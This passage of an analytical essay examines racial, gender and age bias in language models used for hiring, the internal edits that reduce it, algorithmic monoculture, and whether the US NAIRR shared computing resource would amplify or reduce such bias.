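Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the model from using race or gender, regardless of what the CV revealed. The model represents each token as a vector with thousands of dimensions, and some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space. To find the race direction, they used short invented decisions about people whom the text marked as white or black. They averaged the model's vectors for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and rescaled the result to get a vector u of length 1.

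If v is a position, v·u is how far along the arrow it lies. The researchers replaced each v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose the averages lie at 2 and 6 along the arrow, so b is 4. A position at 5.5 moves to 4, and so does one at 1, while everything at right angles to the arrow stays the same. The researchers did this for both race and gender, at every token and in every layer of the model. Moving positions to zero instead of the midpoint badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

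The table gives the results with Meta's company details, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. Positive gaps favour black candidates. The last column shows the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Racial gap before (points) | Racial gap after (points) | Candidates accepted | Exam accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | +11.6 | −0.6 | 40% → 33% | −0.1 |
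| Gemma-3 12B | +10.3 | +0.2 | 54% → 67% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +3.8 | +0.5 | 83% → 87% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | +2.1 | −0.5 | 80% → 79% | −0.5 |

The averages make the result look slightly better than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With individual instructions, the remaining gap was as large as 3.2 points for race and 5.4 for gender.

Although the directions came from short invented cases, removing them also reduced the gaps in real CVs, in a selective hiring test for General Motors and in a test without names. The CVs in that last test instead mentioned an alumni network at a historically black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university (Georgetown or Emory), so withholding names could not have reduced the gap. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the black colleges by 7.6 points before the edit, and the mostly white universities by 1.0 and 2.1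 points respectively after it.

The edit also changed how strict some models were. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias. But Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white and 59% of black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both after it. Making the groups equal doesn't explain why both rates rose so much. To make the edit, an employer would need access to the model's parameters, which OpenAI does not provide for GPT-4o, and would then have to check the model's standards again.

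### Bias that is hidden, reversed or moved

A correction can change a model's answers while leaving the underlying associations in place. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) cites a 2019 finding by Gonen and Goldberg that biased concepts stayed clustered together after researchers removed the bias direction from word vectors. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) finds that tests of behaviour often underestimate the distinctions inside a model. These distinctions are not always harmful, since a model needs information about someone's sex to choose the right pronoun. They matter if the bias returns when the cue or the task changes, as it did in models that praised African Americans but rated their dialect lower. Bias also returned in a test of this kind with the anti-bias prompts, but it mostly did not return with the internal edit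 when a college replaced the name as the cue.

Corrections can also go too far. Google's images of racially varied German soldiers are a clear example, and the hiring gaps that reversed after 2023 are probably another. Gao and colleagues found that models favouring black names tended to favour women's names too, as one would expect if post-training had pushed models towards disadvantaged groups in general. Overcorrection is still bias, but it shows that developers can change the direction of a gap, which they could not do if a model were a fixed copy of its training data.

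Reducing one bias may increase another. Chand and colleagues applied four methods to ten small models, each time targeting stereotypes about race, gender, religion or profession, and then measured all four. The overall score improved significantly for the targeted category in 20.6% of cases, and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the checks on other categories. That score is

L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

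where L measures how well the model tells sensible sentences from irrelevant ones and S is the percentage of stereotyped choices. If L falls from 95 to 80 while S improves from 60 to 55, the score drops from 76 to 72, although the model has become less stereotyped. A lower score may therefore mean a less coherent model instead of a more biased one.

Three of the four methods were also poor at their main task, reducing the targeted stereotype less often than the roughly 50% expected from random changes. Removing a direction in one layer reduced it in 35% of runs, removing a direction in five layers did so in 42.5%, and giving the model an instruction did so in 45%. The fourth method, which edits some of the model's parameters, reduced it in 72.5%. Karvonen and Marks' edit resembles the first two methods, but it covered every layer and moved positions to a midpoint instead of zero, which may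 be why it worked better.

### Whether a gap near zero is success

Resnik's squeezed balloon fits some of these results, but it implies that the total amount of bias stays about the same, which none of the experiments shows. In Karvonen and Marks' tests, the racial and gender gaps both shrank while the models kept most of their exam accuracy. The researchers did not test for bias related to age, disability or other ethnic groups, so bias could have moved there. Repeating the hiring test with those groups, before and after the edit, would show whether it had.

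Closing the gap helps an applicant who would have lost an interview because of their name, even if the model still associates nurses with women. A gap near zero can reasonably count as a success for the decisions, groups and cues researchers have tested. By that standard, the internal edit comes close to refuting (b) for hiring gaps between black and white candidates in four open-weight models. The evidence against (b) is weaker for stereotype associations, because swapping sentences helped with typically male jobs but not with typically female ones.

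## Whether a shared computing resource would amplify bias

Showing that models are biased doesn't settle whether sharing computers would make the bias worse. A model's bias depends on its data and training, while the effect of sharing computers depends on who builds models with them, how large those models are, and how many people end up relying on the same one. Suppose every language model had the same modest bias. A public supercomputer could spread that bias by helping to develop a model that thousands of offices then use, or reduce it by letting more researchers look for a correction. It might do neither if its users worked on unrelated problems, such as battery chemistry.

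The question arose in the United States, where Congress set up a task force to plan a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR).

### What NAIRR shares

The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposes a federation of computers, data, software, test facilities and training, available through one website. Users would have to be based in the United States or belong to an American university, non-profit or small company. The plan would cost an estimated $2.6 billion over six years.

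The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a much smaller pilot in January 2024. By September 2026 it had connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center. NSF has awarded the San Diego centre $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre will coordinate the suppliers, run the website, train users and bring together, in NSF's words, "computing, data, models and tools".

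The award is $7 million a year, while the task force had budgeted $55 million to $65 million a year for the organisation running NAIRR. The award pays mainly for coordinating machines that other institutions own.

How a shared computing resource affects bias depends on what its users share. Two teams can use the same processors to train entirely different models, but if they start from the same dataset or the same finished model, both of their models may inherit its faults.

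### The objection and the reply

The task force asked for public comments in 2021. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, urged it to recommend against building shared infrastructure. They wrote that large language models were "uniquely prone to perpetuating social harms and entrenching biases", and cited Bender and colleagues' paper on very large training sets. They also warned that opening up government data could later lead to racial and gender bias, and that companies could put a model built for research to other uses without oversight.

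Their main objection was that NAIRR would give more power to the largest technology companies, the firms it was supposed to counterbalance. They saw no realistic way to build it soon without renting equipment and tools from those companies. They wanted the money to go to scholarships, research in fields such as law and history, and public consultation.

Consumer Reports (2021), an American consumer organisation, had similar worries but reached the opposite conclusion in a letter of the same date. It gave the example of crime records. Police collect more of them in heavily policed black neighbourhoods, so a program trained on those records may send still more police there. But small companies often have to use incomplete free datasets, and outside researchers can't audit a harmful program without good data. Consumer Reports therefore asked NAIRR to check whether its datasets adequately represent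 groups such as races and genders, to label those that don't, and to publish guidance on audits.

The NAIRR Task Force took a similar view. It noted that in 2020 about 7% of the AI doctorates awarded to US residents went to Hispanic people and 2% to black people, and that women received about a fifth of AI doctorates in North America. It argued that this lack of diversity contributes to biased systems, and that wider access would help people who audit or try to correct them.

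Neither side had tested its prediction. The task force's argument also assumes that a wider range of people will use the computers, which access alone doesn't guarantee. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* reports that the pilot accepted 35 of more than 150 proposals in its first round, and that a considerable proportion went to large universities, which could apply quickly. Smaller institutions often lacked the staff to write a competitive proposal or run the project. Even if a more varied group of researchers notices more failures, companies still have to adopt the corrections.

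The prediction about large companies was partly right. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, and its *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes a University of Michigan team using NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI services to look for energy-storage materials. But universities also supply computers, and two universities will run the operations centre. More corporate power could be harmful in itself, but it increases bias only if it leads more people to rely on biased models.

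### Are larger models more biased?

If larger models were more biased, helping more people train them could increase bias. Some earlier results suggested they are. The more capable models of 2021 made a higher share of stereotyped errors on BBQ, the question-answering test, and Bai and colleagues found that larger models tended to have stronger stereotyped associations. The evidence from 2026 conflicts.

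*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) tested three families of small open-weight models on BBQ. Accuracy rose with size in every family. In Qwen3, it went from 49.1% with 0.6 billion parameters to 89.3% with 8 billion. Bias showed no simple trend. If every biased answer is wrong, as in the paper's example, the largest Qwen3 model gave biased answers to at most 10.7% of the questions. The smallest could have given many more, but some of its errors could instead have come from choosing "unknown" when the text contained the answer.

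Paxton and colleagues compressed models by storing their parameters less precisely, which lets them run on cheaper machines. Of 50 compressed versions, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original. But 20 of those 26 also answered "unknown" more often when they should have given a definite answer. In one model, biased answers fell by 15 percentage points while needless "unknown" answers rose by 16. A team with little computing power might therefore choose a compressed model for its low bias score when the score is low mostly because the model answers "unknown" more often.

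The measured relationship between model size and bias also depends on the format of the test. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) correlates models' size with their measured bias on five tests, for gender, race and religion. When the tests compared groups side by side, the correlation was positive and statistically significant in 9 of the 15 cases, reaching 0.84 for race on one test. When each group appeared alone, it was significant in only 1 of the 15, about what chance would produce. The models also came from different families and versions, so size was not the only difference between them. When the researchers told models to answer at random, a 120-billion-parameter model showed a preference of 2.8% on StereoSet, while a 70-billion-parameter model showed 62.8%.

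Comparisons within a family should be cleaner, but they disagree as well:

- In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a bias score of 2.25, against 1.65 for one with 70 billion. The larger model was also a newer version, so its size may not explain the difference.
- *Melange* (2026) tests models that accept pictures. It measures how much their fairness scores drop when a question relies on an image instead of text. The drop shrank steadily with size in the Qwen2.5-VL family, from 0.345 to 0.098. In the InternVL3.5 family there was no clear trend, and its 38-billion-parameter model had the largest drop of any model tested.
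- In *StereoTales* (2026), all 23 models produced harmful stereotypes in open-ended writing, whatever their size.

A model's size is therefore a poor predictor of how biased it is. Training on more text of the same kind may not affect bias much either, since the smallest OLMo 2 model that Yahia and colleagues studied picked up most of its stereotypes in the first 7% of its pre-training.

NAIRR is also unlikely to produce many of the largest models. Brookings notes that Meta planned to acquire 350,000 of NVIDIA's H100 processors by the end of 2024, while Summit, one of the fastest supercomputers open to academics, had about 27,000 processors of an older type. If scale did increase bias, technology companies' data centres would probably contribute far more to it than NAIRR would.

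### Ten employers and one model

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, each applicant has a 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, chance of being rejected by all ten, so about 10 people would be rejected everywhere. If all ten employers use the same model with the same cut-off and the same information, they make the same decision about each applicant, and 5,000 people would be rejected everywhere.

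Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar models algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. Systemic exclusion occurs when every employer rejects the same person. Neither depends on sharing processors. Ten employers running unrelated models in the same data centre could still exclude only 0.1% of applicants, while ten running one model on separate machines would exclude half.

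Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out in 2021 how a shared hiring algorithm could reduce overall welfare. In 2022, Bommasani and co-authors found that systems with shared training components can produce more similar outcomes. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), the source for both accounts, investigates whether language models from different companies also reject the same people.

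The researchers tested ten open-weight models from ten developers, including Google, Alibaba and IBM, each as a base model and after post-training. A prompt described a job vacancy and two applicants, and the model had to choose one for an interview. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a black or white person, a woman or a man, and someone under 35 or over 45, which made eight versions of an otherwise identical person. They ran each version 20 times, half with the applicants in each order, across 76 occupations, for a total of 121,600 choices per model.

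An applicant counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

| Systemic exclusion rate | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded of the eight groups | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded of the eight groups | 8.3% | 21.7% |

If each model had rejected each applicant at random with a 50% chance, about 1.1% of applicants would have been rejected by at least nine models. The rate was already higher among the base models, and post-training tripled the overall rate.

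Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. With the effect of the demographic changes averaged out, the correlation between two models' decisions rose by 0.377 on average, while the correlation between their biases rose by 0.092. How well an applicant's job titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% after post-training. Because the models had become better at recognising a good match, an applicant who matched a job poorly was more likely to be rejected by every model.

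The researchers changed only names and graduation years, so qualifications can't explain the differences between the eight groups. Age was the main cause: after post-training, the average exclusion rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. In the base models, older applicants' chance of an interview was already about 2 percentage points lower than younger applicants', and post-training widened the gap by 3.6 points. The change went against older applicants in eight of the ten models, and IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to one of 10 points. Post-training also slightly favoured black and female applicants on average, but much of that effect came from a few unusual models.

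Bone and colleagues could trace the age gap more closely in the model Olmo 3 because its developer publishes intermediate versions. The gap grew from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and changed little afterwards.

Whether post-training increased inequality between the groups depends on the measure. The difference between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Even so, an older applicant was clearly more likely to lose almost everywhere after post-training than before it.

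The exclusion rates are less informative because all ten models considered the same vacancy and the same rival. Real applicants face different rivals at different employers, so they have more chances to be chosen. The rates also depend heavily on the format. When the models scored one applicant at a time, exclusion rates ranged from 47% to 55% across groups after post-training, compared with less than 1% for the base models.

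The ten developers produced this agreement without a shared supercomputer. Bone and colleagues suggest that common training data and similar post-training methods may be responsible, and they recommend that companies make their own post-training datasets instead of relying on the same public ones. That advice matters for NAIRR, which will distribute data and models as well as computing time. If hundreds of teams trained hiring models on one NAIRR dataset that was biased against older workers, all of their models could inherit the bias. Correcting the dataset early could benefit every team, which is a good reason to carry out the checks Consumer Reports asked for.

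### Evidence from real applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The software used no language models, but the records show what happened to real applicants when many employers relied on one supplier.

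On average, pymetrics recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications. If its recommendations had been independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected for all four, and about 0.02% of those who applied for ten would have been rejected for all ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation using each position's own rejection rate and still found more people rejected for every position than chance would produce. Few people had applied to different employers that used the same model, but pymetrics kept applicants' game results for up to 330 days, so different models often assessed a person using the same results.

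The researchers compared this with Kline, Rose and Walters' audit of large American companies, in which the number of applicants rejected by every employer was about what independent decisions would produce. They conclude that the extra exclusion may be distinctive to centralised screening. However, the audit used invented applicants who were about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so independent recruiters would also tend to reject some of the same people. A fairer comparison would have unrelated screening companies judge the same real applicants.

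When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models for the study, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But applicants needed to apply to 25 jobs to bring their risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

A supplier's overall average can also hide discrimination. Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the rule for black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from black people.

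### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the danger of exclusion has been exaggerated. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Once the first employer hires its favourite, the next can hire the runner-up from the same ranking, so rejection by one employer doesn't imply rejection by all.

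This limits what the ten-employer example shows. If all ten use one model with a fixed cut-off, half the applicants never reach a human recruiter, but employers who can't fill their vacancies would presumably lower the cut-off. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove in a single algorithm than in the combined results of many.

But a fixed number of jobs doesn't determine who gets them. If the shared algorithm scores older people lower, more of the ten left without work will be old. Using a variety of algorithms helps only if their biases differ. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, all ten post-trained models favoured younger applicants, so an older person would gain little if employers switched from one model to a mixture of ten.

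Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously. Several independent algorithms can make up for one another's mistakes, and a single algorithm tends to keep choosing familiar kinds of candidates instead of learning about new ones. Combining many algorithms into one could solve this, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether employers could do this in practice.

### Bias research with NAIRR computers

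Wider access has already supported some research on bias. The University of Utah announced that Vivek Srikumar's team was in the pilot's first round, with 20,000 hours on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The project was to test the accuracy, robustness and bias of compressed language models.

*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports results from that team and credits the NAIRR pilot. The team compressed four models, versions of Llama 2 and Tülu 2, in 35 ways each, either by deleting parameters or by storing them less precisely. After the crudest deletions, toxicity scores fell almost to zero, but only because the models no longer wrote intelligible English. On BBQ's clear questions, deleting parameters reduced accuracy and increased bias.

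Storing the parameters less precisely mostly preserved the average level of bias, but bias still changed for particular groups. One such method raised a Llama 2 model's bias score for age by 9.4 points and lowered its score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2. Xu and colleagues also found that a Llama 2 model with half its parameters deleted still predicted standard English better than the full model predicted African American English. Speakers of African American English could therefore pay to run a model twice the size and still get worse results.

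This is the kind of research that Consumer Reports and the task force hoped for, though it identifies a problem without fixing it. Many other projects have little to do with social bias. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* mentions studies of privacy and language model safety, but also of permafrost, medical images and agricultural pests.

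Some bias research needs little computing power. Bone and colleagues' final run took about 24 hours on a single processor. A public resource matters more for experiments that retrain models, such as the comparison of 25 training mixtures described earlier, because such experiments can show where a bias comes from and whether changing the data removes it.

### How to measure the effect

None of these studies measures whether a shared computing resource raises or lowers bias. Researchers could use the pilot's selection process to measure this by comparing teams whose proposals narrowly succeeded with teams that narrowly missed out, and following both for several years. They would test each group's released models for bias, count the people who used them, and record which corrections other developers adopted. A lottery among proposals of similar quality would be better, because otherwise the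 successful teams may come from richer universities than the unsuccessful ones.

The study would also need to check whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose ten hiring models each wrongly reject 10% of qualified older applicants, and a shared NAIRR dataset reduces that to 8%. The average has improved, but if the errors used to be independent and now coincide completely, the share of these applicants whom all ten models wrongly reject rises from almost zero to 8%.
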